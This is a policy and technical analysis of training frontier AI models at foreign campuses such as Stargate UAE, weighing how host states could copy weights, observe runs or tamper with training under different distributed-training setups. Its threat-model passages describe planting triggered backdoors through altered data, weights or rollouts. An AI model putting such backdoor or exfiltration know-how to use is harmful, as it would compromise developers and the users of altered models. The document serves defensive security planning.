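# Training frontier AI models in foreign host countries: can a site be isolated from the host state?

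## AI campuses abroad and the risk from the host state

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the world's most capable AI models. The developer (the company that trains and owns the model) runs tens or hundreds of thousands of linked, specialized chips for weeks or months, in data centers that can draw as much electricity as a city. Developers have done most of this work in the United States. Since 2025, American companies have also agreed to build or use very large computing campuses abroad, especially in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which offer cheap energy and plenty of capital.

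The host state is the country where a campus stands, including its intelligence services. The home state is the developer's own country, usually the United States. A host state licenses the buildings, supplies the power and regulates the fibre. It can give orders to the local operator, the host-country company that owns, builds or runs the data center. A developer that trains a model on such a campus is therefore exposed to a foreign government, and the practical problem is how far locks, contracts and encryption can keep that government out.

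### What a training run produces

A large language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights. In each step the chips pass a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted that text (the loss), and work out the gradient: for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A rule called the optimizer then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

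new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

Adam, a widely used optimizer, also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set how much each weight changes. In pretraining, the developer repeats this step many times on a vast body of text. In post-training, the developer uses chosen examples and scored practice tasks to turn the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent.

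The model weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The training state is larger because it also includes the gradients and the optimizer's values, which a developer needs to continue training from the same point. During a run, the system periodically saves a copy of the training state, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure erases hours of work rather than weeks.

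A model's files are small compared with the data center that produces them. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Training commonly keeps a more precise four-byte copy of each weight, plus four bytes for each of Adam's two averages. A checkpoint therefore takes up about 12 terabytes, not counting the gradients, which the chips can recompute. A single commercial solid-state drive can hold that. Sending the weights over a 10-gigabit line would take about 27 minutes, and sending the checkpoint would take under three hours. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, also estimate that the finished weights of an advanced model take up a few terabytes. They add that weights are easier to steal than most industrial secrets because a thief does not need to understand the algorithms behind them.

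A state might want such a copy because it costs almost nothing, while the developer may have spent billions of dollars on chips, data and salaries. A state that holds the weights can use the model for intelligence, military or hacking work with no record on the developer's side, and can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. It needs chips to run the model, which a Gulf host has. Patel and colleagues describe a quota of 500,000 top-tier Nvidia chips a year for the UAE, of which the local company G42 would keep a fifth. Copying the training state as well would let a thief continue the run, which matters most to a country with its own AI developers. A checkpoint from early in a run is worth little. By the end of pretraining, a checkpoint contains most of what the model knows, but the thief would have to do the post-training.

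### The sites as they stand in December 2026

Stargate UAE is the best documented of the foreign campuses. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* (May 2025) presented it as the first site outside the United States in Stargate, the company's data-center programme with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI promised one gigawatt (GW) of capacity in Abu Dhabi, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, with the first 200 megawatts (MW) in 2026. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is building the cluster. OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to an official Emirati notice, *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025).

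The first phase appears to be late. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reported a completion date that has now passed. In late October G42 still gave only the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), and as of early December no one has publicly reported that the cluster is running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of large data centers, listed the site as "under construction" with zero megawatts in operation after an update on November 18. The entry projects 200 MW for December 2026, but its newest satellite image dates from November 2025, when two buildings stood partly finished, so the projection is a year-old estimate of construction speed.

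Epoch AI expects the cluster to reach its full gigawatt around January 2028. It estimates that the cluster would then have the computing power of about two million Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion. It thinks G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. If so, OpenAI's models would run on machines owned by a company close to the host government.

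Stargate UAE is the first part of the UAE-US AI Campus, which has a planned capacity of 5 GW. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a single campus of 10 square miles that G42 would build and operate with American partners. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising this plan after Iranian missile and drone attacks on the country, and four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the UAE. The Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), adds that the first phase should go ahead on its present site with some added protection. Officials are considering underground buildings, and halls inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 replied that work was progressing as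 planned and that it kept the project's details under review. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan.

Spreading the compute across several sites in the host country would make it harder to destroy from the air. It would offer less protection against the host state, since every site would still be on its territory. It could also make isolation harder. The developer would have to inspect several perimeters and vet several sets of local staff, and a training run spread over the sites would send its traffic across the country on fibre that the host regulates.

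In Saudi Arabia the main company is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. The fund now holds 51% and the state oil company Aramco 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The financing in that report comes from another state body, the National Infrastructure Fund, and pays for chips, substations and grid connections. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) gave Humain's targets as 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034; two months later Arab News gave 3 GW by 2030. All the data centers in the kingdom together had 467 MW in early 2026, so even the lower 2030 target is about four times the national total.

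Actual construction is more modest. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that by September work had begun on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea. In October Humain announced up to 84 MW of new Nvidia systems, of which 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The customer's share has a target date of June 2027 and still depends on final agreements, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Humain also plans a site of at least 500 MW with xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk.

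OpenAI has also announced projects in allied and partner countries, including Stargate Norway and Stargate UK, both from 2025, and capacity in India. It presented the UK project as local computing power for running its models when jurisdiction matters.

### Whether anyone plans to train frontier models there

Most public descriptions of these sites are about inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' queries. Inference benefits from being near the user, because distance adds delay. The Commerce Department promotes the Abu Dhabi campus as a place from which American cloud companies can serve nearly half the world's population with little delay. In its announcement, OpenAI mentions nationwide access to ChatGPT and the use of its tools in Emirati government, energy and health care, but not training at the site.

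Neither text rules out training. The Commerce Department reserves the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, but does not specify what they may use it for. OpenAI describes Stargate as a whole as a way to build frontier-scale computing around the world. Patel and colleagues, who are industry analysts, wrote in 2025 that the campus would serve both training and inference, but no developer has confirmed this. Frontier training at Stargate UAE is therefore possible, but nobody has publicly committed to it.

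The xAI project in Saudi Arabia comes closer to a stated plan. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported Musk's announcement of the site. Blackridge Research's *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia* describes it as a platform for training and deploying frontier models, and Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* reports that a first cluster of about 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would support the training of future versions of Grok, xAI's model. The latter two are trade-press accounts of a plan from November 2025, and there is no public confirmation that xAI has trained anything there. The first cluster would also need less than a tenth of the site's planned 500 MW. Humain's October expansion allots 14 MW to about 6,000 chips of the same generation, and at that ratio 18,000 chips would need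 about 42 MW.

Stargate UAE would be large enough for training as well as inference. Epoch AI estimates that its first 200 MW would provide the equivalent of about 253,000 H100s. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, a leading open model of 2024, on about 16,000. A site that opens for inference could take on training later with little or no new construction, so a developer or regulator who approves one because it is meant for inference should ask what would prevent that change.

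Running inference abroad also puts the weights abroad, because the machines must hold them in memory to answer a query. A site that serves a developer's best model therefore holds what a thief would most want. Training adds the training state, the data, the code and the chance to alter a model before anyone uses it. The two kinds of work also overlap. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) counts inference for research as part of developing frontier models. It argues that the useful question is which assets and workloads can go to which countries and on what conditions.

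### What a host state could do with its access

The most obvious harm is theft of the weights. An intruder needs to reach them in readable form only once to copy them. The original stays in place, so the developer may never learn of the theft, and no court or treaty can undo it.

Tampering takes more skill. Someone who can alter the training data, code or weights can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. For example, a model might write subtly insecure software whenever a request mentions a particular ministry. The intruder has to plant the backdoor while keeping the loss and the developer's test results looking normal. If it works, the developer delivers the altered model to its customers, including those in the home state. Brookings lists this as a concern because critical functions may come to depend on such systems.

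A host state could also observe the site without interfering. From logs, network traffic and talkative staff, it can learn which experiments a developer runs, which methods the developer has adopted and what data it uses. This information may help a rival more than a copy of one model that will soon be out of date. At an inference site, the host may also see what users ask, including users in governments and companies. Even where encryption hides the content, the host can tell from a building's power draw roughly when a large run starts, stops or fails.

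The host can also seize the site or shut it down by cutting the electricity, withdrawing a permit or sending soldiers. The developer would know at once. With a recent checkpoint stored in another country, it would lose hours of training progress, plus the use of the chips for as long as the dispute lasted. Finding replacement capacity could take far longer. Brookings is more worried about the threat than the act, because once a large part of American AI depends on a foreign site, the host gains leverage in any diplomatic quarrel, and the cost of moving makes that leverage hard to escape.

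A protection against one of these harms may not protect against another. Encryption can prevent copying, but the host could still cut the power. Spare capacity at home helps the developer recover from a shutdown but does not help once the weights have been copied. For a training site, copying and tampering deserve the most attention because a host could do either in secret and the developer could not fully undo the result. A shutdown would be public and would damage the host's reputation as a safe place to invest.

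### The host as thief and the host as route

Much of the American debate about the Gulf deals has been about China. According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, and both governments promised tighter checks on who uses the campus. The main worry was that the chips might be passed on to China. Patel and colleagues thought this unlikely because American companies would run or rent most of the machines. They quoted David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, who said an inspector could confirm the chips were still there by counting server racks.

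Counting works for chips. It cannot detect the theft of weights, which leaves every rack in place.

A third state could obtain the weights through the host country by recruiting a technician at the local operator, tampering with a supplier's equipment or tapping a carrier's cable. The host government would then be a victim too, and its security services would have reason to help the developer. The host could also steal the weights itself and pass them to the third state as a favour or in trade. Both states would then have the weights, and the host would have a strong reason to obstruct an investigation.

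A developer's choice of defences should depend on whether the threat comes from the host state or from another country. Against insider threats, Patel and colleagues recommend background checks, training and continual liaison with American and Emirati intelligence agencies. That is sound advice if the danger is a Chinese recruiter in Abu Dhabi, but if it is the Emirati service, that service would learn through the liaison how the site screens its staff, and perhaps gain a say in who passes. A security plan therefore has to state, for each measure, whether it still works when the host is the attacker.

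### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for such attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report by the American research institute RAND. It sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and gives each class a security level (SL). A system at a given level should probably withstand attackers of the matching class.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Rough resources for one operation |
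|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

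Nevo and colleagues concluded that SL5 was out of reach in 2024 and that developers would need help from national-security agencies to reach it. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has since recommended RAND levels for models that reach particular dangerous capabilities, and the SL5 Task Force has worked on turning the top level into requirements that engineers can build to. The budgets in the table are dated because they assume human hackers, and AI agents have made skilled attacks cheaper.

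The scale also does not fit host states well. It ranks attackers by what they can spend, and much of that spending goes on getting into the site, getting onto its network and winning the trust of someone who works there. A host state may already have this access through its police, its telecom carriers and its power over the local operator. An intelligence service that could not mount an SL5 operation against a data center in Texas might manage the equivalent against one in its own country. A rating a developer earns at home therefore does not carry over to the same equipment in Abu Dhabi, and someone has to assess the site again, assuming an attacker who starts inside the perimeter.

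## Deciding which parts of a training run to place abroad

A developer can place part of a training run in a host country and keep the rest at home. Training was once a single job, but Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes it as a range of workloads that now includes pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. Each workload needs different files on its machines, and a host state can copy or alter only the files on the machines it hosts.

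Developers also have a practical reason to divide the work. Limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centers (Shilov, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, 2026). Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart (GeekWire, *What is an AI superfactory?*), and describes them as a network that supports a single job (Microsoft, *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*). Both sites are in the United States, whereas a multi-country run uses sites in two or more countries. The largest companies can still do without multi-country runs. Meta built its recent Muse models on the first phase of Prometheus, its own gigawatt-scale cluster (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, *Inside Prometheus*, 2026).

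### File sizes and copying times

The weights of a hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters (or weights) take up 4 terabytes (TB) at two bytes each. Training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, made up of the 12 that go into a checkpoint, two for the weight and two for the gradient. A site that trains the whole model therefore holds about 32 TB.

| Link speed | Time to copy the weights (4 TB) | Time to copy the training state (32 TB) |
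|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) | 80 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 9 hours | 3 days |

*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives transfer times consistent with this arithmetic for a much smaller model. Sending 16 gigabytes takes 1.3 seconds at 100 Gb/s and 128 seconds at 1 Gb/s.

A cap on outgoing traffic would slow theft over the network, but it would not stop a technician from carrying data out on a portable drive. Whether the developer can impose a cap depends on how much data the site has to send home, which differs greatly between the methods below.

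### A full copy of the model in each country

The usual way to scale up a pretraining run is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the groups average their gradients so all the copies change in the same way. If one group is in Texas and another is in Abu Dhabi, the Abu Dhabi site holds the complete training state.

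This method also needs very high bandwidth between sites. If one step of the hypothetical run took ten seconds, each site would have to send and receive 4 TB of gradients in that time, an average of 3.2 terabits per second in each direction.

Engineers often split each copy of the model across many chips so that no single chip holds all of it, but a host that can reach every chip in the building could still see the whole model. Splitting one copy between two countries would not hide it either. Each chip must fetch the weights it lacks before it can compute with them, so every weight would pass through the foreign site at every step.

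Low-communication methods cut the traffic. In the best known, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), each site trains its own copy alone for a number of steps, H, before the sites compare results. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, set out the rule. The sites first work out an "outer gradient", which measures how far their copies have moved since they last synchronized:

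outer gradient = average over all sites of (weights at the last synchronization − the site's weights now)

A second optimizer uses the outer gradient to update the shared weights, and every site continues training from them. With H = 24, the hypothetical run would exchange 4 TB every four minutes, which is about 133 Gb/s in each direction. With H = 128, it would need 25 Gb/s.

In Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, the sites also no longer have to wait for one another. A central program called the syncer collects one piece of the model at a time from whichever sites are ready, merges the versions and sends back the result. Douillard and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on eight separate groups of chips and matched the results of ordinary data parallelism. Their 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for the conventional run, using about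 a hundredth of the bandwidth. Google DeepMind (2026) reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 Gb/s.

Other results are less favourable. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), a DiLoCo model trained with the same amount of computing gets worse as the number of sites or the gap between synchronizations grows. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), a small language model trained on two machines had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 34.1 with ordinary data parallelism, 35.4 when the machines synchronized every 128 steps and 36.4 when they did so every 512. On four machines, however, the 128-step version beat the ordinary one, so some of these differences may be noise. A run with two or three sites and frequent synchronization would probably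 lose little quality, but nobody has publicly shown this for a model near 2 trillion parameters. The 12-billion-parameter model is less than a hundredth of that size.

DiLoCo does not reduce what the foreign site holds. Each site needs its own full copy of the model and its own optimizer values, so a thief could take enough to continue the run. The site must also regularly send home data equal in size to the full model, so the developer cannot cap outgoing traffic low enough to hinder theft.

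A shutdown would do less harm if the developer kept the syncer at home, because it could lose the Abu Dhabi site and continue training more slowly at the remaining sites. Douillard and colleagues added and removed groups of chips while training a 2-billion-parameter model and saw no clear loss of quality.

Tampering at a foreign site could affect every site's copy of the model, because the syncer merges whatever the foreign site sends. In the published design, a site's influence on the merged weights depends on how much text it has processed, and the site reports that figure itself. Whoever controlled a foreign site could inflate the figure to give an altered update more weight. Douillard and colleagues designed the system to survive broken hardware, so a developer using it in a host country would have to add its own limits on how much any one site can change the model.

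### Splitting the layers between countries

A language model consists of layers that process a text one after another. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds only some of the layers. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives the example of GPT-3, whose 96 layers could be split across eight chips with 12 layers each. For every batch of text, the first group computes its layers and passes its output, called activations, to the next group. Once the last group has calculated the loss, gradients pass back through the groups in reverse order. *GeoTrain* (2026) uses this method for widely separated sites because only neighbouring groups exchange data.

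This method keeps part of the weights out of the host country. With half the layers in Texas and half in Abu Dhabi, each site would hold 2 TB of weights and 16 TB of training state. Two other methods also divide the weights. Tensor parallelism splits each layer between chips, and expert parallelism spreads out the specialized sub-networks in some models. In *CrossPipe*, Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025) consider both methods poorly suited to links between distant data centers, because the chips have to exchange data at every layer.

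Distance is one difficulty. Texas and Abu Dhabi are about 13,000 km apart, and light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a meter of fibre, so a signal needs at least 65 milliseconds (ms) each way. Real cables add to this because they do not follow the shortest line. If the Texas chips waited for each small batch to return from Abu Dhabi before starting the next, they would sit idle for at least 130 ms every time.

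Chen and colleagues measured how much of this waiting better scheduling can remove. They ran a model with layers the size of Llama 3 70B's on a supercomputer and added artificial delays between two halves of the machine. With a standard schedule, a delay of about 76 ms per crossing and a modest bandwidth limit increased the time per batch from 0.151 to 0.242 seconds. That delay is slightly longer than the distance to Abu Dhabi would cause. A schedule that kept more batches in progress took 0.115 seconds per batch despite the delay, but it needed twice the memory for activations and twice as many batches per training step.

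Low bandwidth is harder to work around than delay. In a simulation of training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, delays of 4 to 128 ms made little difference. Over a link of 64 gigabytes per second (512 Gb/s), the split run took 1.3 times as long as a run in one data center. Splitting the model's layers between sites was still faster than data parallelism on slow links, by about a factor of three at 4 gigabytes per second.

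Suppose the hypothetical model processes 20 million tokens (pieces of words) in each ten-second step and passes 16,384 two-byte numbers per token across the border, as the large Llama model would. That makes 655 gigabytes per step, or about 520 Gb/s, in each direction throughout the run. An interruption on the cable or a shutdown by the host would soon stop both sites. Anyone who tapped the line could also record the activations, a risk that falls under link protection.

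### What half a model is worth to a thief

A thief who stole half a model could not run that half on its own. The first layers turn words into lists of numbers, the middle layers transform those lists, and the last layers use them to predict the next word. The thief would have to train a substitute for the missing half, and how hard that is depends on which half is missing.

A site that holds the first layers also receives the training text, so a thief who stole those layers could attach new final layers and train them on that text. A site that holds the last layers needs the correct next words to calculate the loss, so it also receives the text, along with the activations that the home site produced from it. A thief could use these pairs of text and activations to train a replacement for the missing first layers.

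A site with only middle layers receives activations and gradients but no text. A thief would have to rebuild both ends of the model without knowing which words the numbers represent, although someone with enough recorded activations might reconstruct some of the text. This arrangement gives the most protection, but every batch crosses the border four times instead of twice, which would double the traffic in the example to more than 1 terabit per second each way. Chen and colleagues also found that schedules with more crossings are more affected by delay.

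The quality of a repaired model is uncertain. It would probably be worse than the original, and making it would take a lot of computing, but a host with a gigawatt campus has the chips. Once the developer releases the finished model, the thief could also collect its answers through the public service and train the repaired copy to imitate them. Holding back some layers therefore makes theft slower and more expensive, but a developer should not count on it for more than that. It protects even less against tampering, because the developer will build the layers trained abroad into the finished model.

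### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards good attempts. Each attempt is called a rollout. The machines that generate rollouts only run the model, while a separate cluster, the trainer, computes gradients and updates the weights. The developer can therefore keep the trainer at home and generate the rollouts abroad.

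RL is the part of training with the best evidence of working across borders at large scale. The coding-software company Cursor trained a 1.04-trillion-parameter model this way, with rollouts running on clusters in the United States and Europe (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). After every training step, the trainer uploaded only the changes to the weights, "a handful of gigabytes", and each cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the full model. The changes are small because an RL step alters few of the weights, about 1 to 3% in measurements by Ruan and colleagues. Their system, tested on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters in up to four regions, came within 8.91% of the speed of a single well-connected data center.

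The rollout site still needs the whole model. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a rollout fleet, physically separate from the trainer, in which every replica holds the full weights. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) notes that earlier systems for scattered machines send the full model to every worker, and proposes sending small add-on matrices called adapters instead. Adapters save bandwidth, but the underlying model must already be at the site for them to work.

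The site does not need the gradients and optimizer values, so it would hold 4 TB of the hypothetical model's 32 TB. It might hold even less if the weights were stored in a four-bit number format, which Composer 2 used in its expert layers to make rollouts faster. The hypothetical weights would then take up little more than 1 TB. A thief could run the four-bit copy immediately, but it would be a worse starting point for further training.

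Rollouts also make it easier to cap outgoing traffic, because the site mainly sends back text. At a cap of 100 megabits per second, sending the 4 TB of weights out over the network would take almost four days. The cap has to be looser if the trainer needs more than the text. Cursor's rollout clusters, for example, also reported which of the model's specialized sub-networks had processed each token at each layer.

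A host could tamper with the returned rollouts. The trainer can use its own copy of the model to calculate how likely each returned token was, so crude forgeries would stand out. This check would not catch a host that passed on only some of the genuine rollouts to push the training in one direction. The host could also read the tasks and learn which skills the developer is working on. Cursor ran its coding environments as a service separate from the rollout clusters, and a developer could keep such environments, with their scoring programs, at home.

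Computationally, rollouts are inference. They would therefore suit Stargate UAE, for which the Abu Dhabi Media Office promised "nation-scale compute, and low latency inferencing" (quoted in Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*). A permit that allowed inference but banned "training" might also allow rollouts unless it mentioned them.

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in later training. The developer has more freedom to generate it abroad because the model that writes it need not be the developer's best. If the developer uses a model whose weights are already public, the site holds no secret weights. The host could still tamper with the text, for instance by adding documents that plant a backdoor, so the developer should filter it at home as carefully as it would filter pages from the open web.

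### Early checkpoints, code and older models

A developer might do the first half of pretraining abroad and then bring the run home. Moving the 32 TB checkpoint would take minutes on a fast link, and the host would never have the finished model. But a model's loss falls fastest early in training, so a checkpoint from halfway through may already have much of the final model's general ability. Anyone who stole it would need data and chips to finish training it.

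The case of Composer 2 suggests that keeping only the last stages of training at home would not protect a model from a host with good engineers. Cursor built Composer 2 by adding more pretraining and RL to Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On Cursor's own coding benchmark, the score rose from 36.0 to 61.3, above Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (58.2) and just below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9). The gain was far smaller on the public benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, from the 73.0 that Moonshot reported to 73.7. Kimi K2.5 was also a finished model, so the case is weak evidence about what a host could do with a checkpoint from halfway through a run.

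Training code can be valuable even without the model's weights. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes some of the failures that shape such code. One shortcut in the chips' arithmetic made training break down after roughly a hundred RL steps, and a standard four-bit format let information about later words leak into earlier ones. Cursor published these lessons, but if a company keeps its own secret, anyone who can read its code could learn them, along with the model's design, the mix of training data and the methods for scoring answers. A site that does any kind of training needs much more of this code than a rollout site, which needs only the software that runs the model.

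A small model can still be risky to train abroad. Researchers try new methods on small models first, so an experiment's code may contain the developer's most recent discovery even if its weights are worthless. An older model's methods may be widely known, but its weights keep some value until rivals or open models catch up. The safest work to send abroad combines public weights with ordinary software, for example using an open model to sort and label web text.

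### Comparing the options

Brookings notes that training depends far less on location than inference does, so the case for training in the Gulf rests on power, money and speed of construction. A developer can weigh those benefits against what each option would expose to the host. If it could not accept the host obtaining its newest model's weights, it should keep both pretraining and RL rollouts for that model at home, unless the chips can reliably keep the weights encrypted during computation. If it could accept that loss, rollouts are the better choice for the foreign site because they need only modest network links, leave the optimizer values at home and have already worked across an ocean with a trillion-parameter model.

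| Work placed abroad | What the host could reach | Performance lost | Harms that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with ordinary data parallelism | All weights and training state, code, part of the data | Severe without links of several terabits per second | Copying, tampering, observation; a shutdown interrupts the whole run |
| Pretraining with DiLoCo | The same | Little up to 9 billion parameters; unknown at frontier scale | Copying, tampering, observation; a shutdown removes only that site's computing power |
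| Some of the layers | Part of the weights and training state, code; the text too, unless the site has only middle layers | About 1.3 times the training time at 512 Gb/s, in simulation | Copying of a part, tampering, observation; a shutdown stops the run |
| First half of pretraining, rest at home | All weights and training state up to the handover, code, data | Little, apart from the move | Copying of an unfinished model, tampering, observation; shutdown until the handover |
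| RL rollouts | All current weights, tasks and answers; no optimizer values | Up to about 9% in tests on small models | Copying, tampering through the rollouts, observation; a shutdown slows the run |
| Synthetic data from a public model | Instructions and generated text | None for the main run; the text may be weaker | Tampering with the text, observation; a shutdown delays the data |
| Small experiments | Code and new methods, weights of little value | None for the main run | Mainly observation; tampering could mislead researchers; a shutdown delays results |
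| Running older models | Older weights, users' queries | None for the main run | Copying of older weights, tampering with answers, observation; a shutdown cuts off users |

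## Finding out who can physically reach the site, and limiting it

The comparison of workloads assumed that a host could reach everything at a site in its country. Its actual reach depends on the people who build, power, guard and repair the site. An access map lists those people and records what each group can touch, at which stage of the site's life, and who can give it orders. A developer should draw one up before signing a lease, because some protections work only if they are in place before builders pour the concrete.

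### How to map access

A host state would want the weights, code and encryption keys, so the developer first marks on the site plan every place where these exist in readable form. These places include the servers' memory, the storage systems, the consoles that technicians use to restart and update machines, and the shelf where failed drives are kept before disposal. The developer then marks the places from which someone could observe or interfere with that equipment, such as power rooms, cooling controls, cable ducts and ceiling voids.

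For each place, the developer lists who goes there during design, construction, delivery, operation, repair and disposal. For each group, it needs to know whether members can enter alone, whether they can carry equipment in or out, and whether the developer would have its own record of the visit or only the contractor's. It also has to find out who can give them orders, which often means identifying the owners of the company named in the contract.

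A map based on contracts will miss some people. Comparing it with a month of gate logs, delivery notes and invoices should reveal most of them. The developer should repeat the exercise whenever a new construction phase starts.

### The map for Stargate UAE

Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is building the site, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* reported that G42 is paying for the buildings.

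Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to The Straits Times. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that he is also G42's chairman, and the official notice on mohamedbinzayed.ae lists him as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. In other countries, an intelligence service that wanted a door left open might have to persuade or compel a private company, but G42's chairman already holds one of the state's most senior security posts. A developer should therefore map G42 as part of the host state, even though most of its employees are presumably ordinary engineers and managers.

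| Who | At Stargate UAE | What they can touch | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Not public | Ground, roads, cable routes | Before construction, then whenever the lease allows entry |
| Builder | Khazna and its contractors | Foundations, walls, ducts, power and cooling plant, drawings | Long before the chips arrive, and again in each expansion |
| Chip owner | Not confirmed; Epoch AI expects G42 | Servers and their replacements | Delivery, major repairs, end of the lease |
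| Data center operator | OpenAI and Oracle; who runs the power, cooling and door locks is not public | Plant rooms, locks, cameras, fire systems | Every day |
| Cloud operator | Probably Oracle | Server management, storage, software updates | Every day, on site or remotely |
| Utility | Not public; nuclear, solar and gas supply | Substations, meters, water pipes | All the time, mostly from outside the halls |
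| Telecom carrier | Not public; Cisco supplies network equipment | Fibre up to the room where it enters the building | All the time |
| Customs | Emirati state | Crates of servers, spare parts and tools | Every import and export |
| Fire and police services | Emirati state | Any room in an emergency | Inspections, alarms, investigations |
| Guards | Not public | Gates, badges, camera recordings | Day and night |
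| Cleaners | Not public | Offices, corridors, waste | Daily, often when few others are there |
| Repair contractors | Not public | Servers, drives, cables, pumps | After a fault and during maintenance |

The announcements leave open who will own the chips and what "operate" covers, and either could change the risk considerably. An owner of chips may have the right to inspect them or take them away after a dispute. At Stargate UAE the owner may be an American company, because in October 2025, according to Semafor, Washington had just approved chip exports to the country only for companies such as Oracle. As for operation, landlords of leased data centers often keep control of the cooling, electrical switchgear and cameras. If Khazna does so here, G42's staff will have a reason to be inside the buildings every day.

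The utility will be able to monitor the campus unusually closely. At its full 5 GW, the campus could draw a quarter as much power as the UAE currently uses, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that attackers who manipulate a data center's workload could raise or lower the center's demand by more than 100 MW and endanger the grid. Grid engineers therefore have a legitimate reason to want their own meters and control equipment on the site, and the developer will find it hard to refuse.

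The war with Iran may also give the armed forces access to the site. The Straits Times reported that the first phase stands near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and that planners are adding missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment to the redesigned project. Emirati crews would presumably run these systems, and it would be hard to object if they kept radio equipment near the data halls.

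### Why construction is the most dangerous phase

During construction, thousands of people have access to a site before it holds any secrets, and concrete soon covers anything a worker leaves inside a wall. The best-documented case of a host using this opportunity is the American embassy in Moscow. A 1972 agreement let Soviet workers put up the new embassy building and make large parts of it elsewhere. "We knew the Soviets were going to bug us," the head of diplomatic security told Congress in 1987, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State*. American officials had a plan for finding the listening devices, but it failed.

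The Soviet Union was building a new embassy in Washington at the same time. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compared how each country supervised its site.

| | Soviet site in Washington | American site in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | About 30 Soviet staff for 100 workers | 20 to 30 American sailors for 600 to 800 workers |
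| Concrete | Poured on site only | Precast off site by the Soviets, with no American present |
| Drawings | Rooms marked only as office space | Almost every office labelled by name |
| Materials | Full inspection; work stopped if in doubt | Looser inspection; the schedule came first |
| Cameras | Inside and outside the buildings | Soon out of action after a series of "mishaps" |

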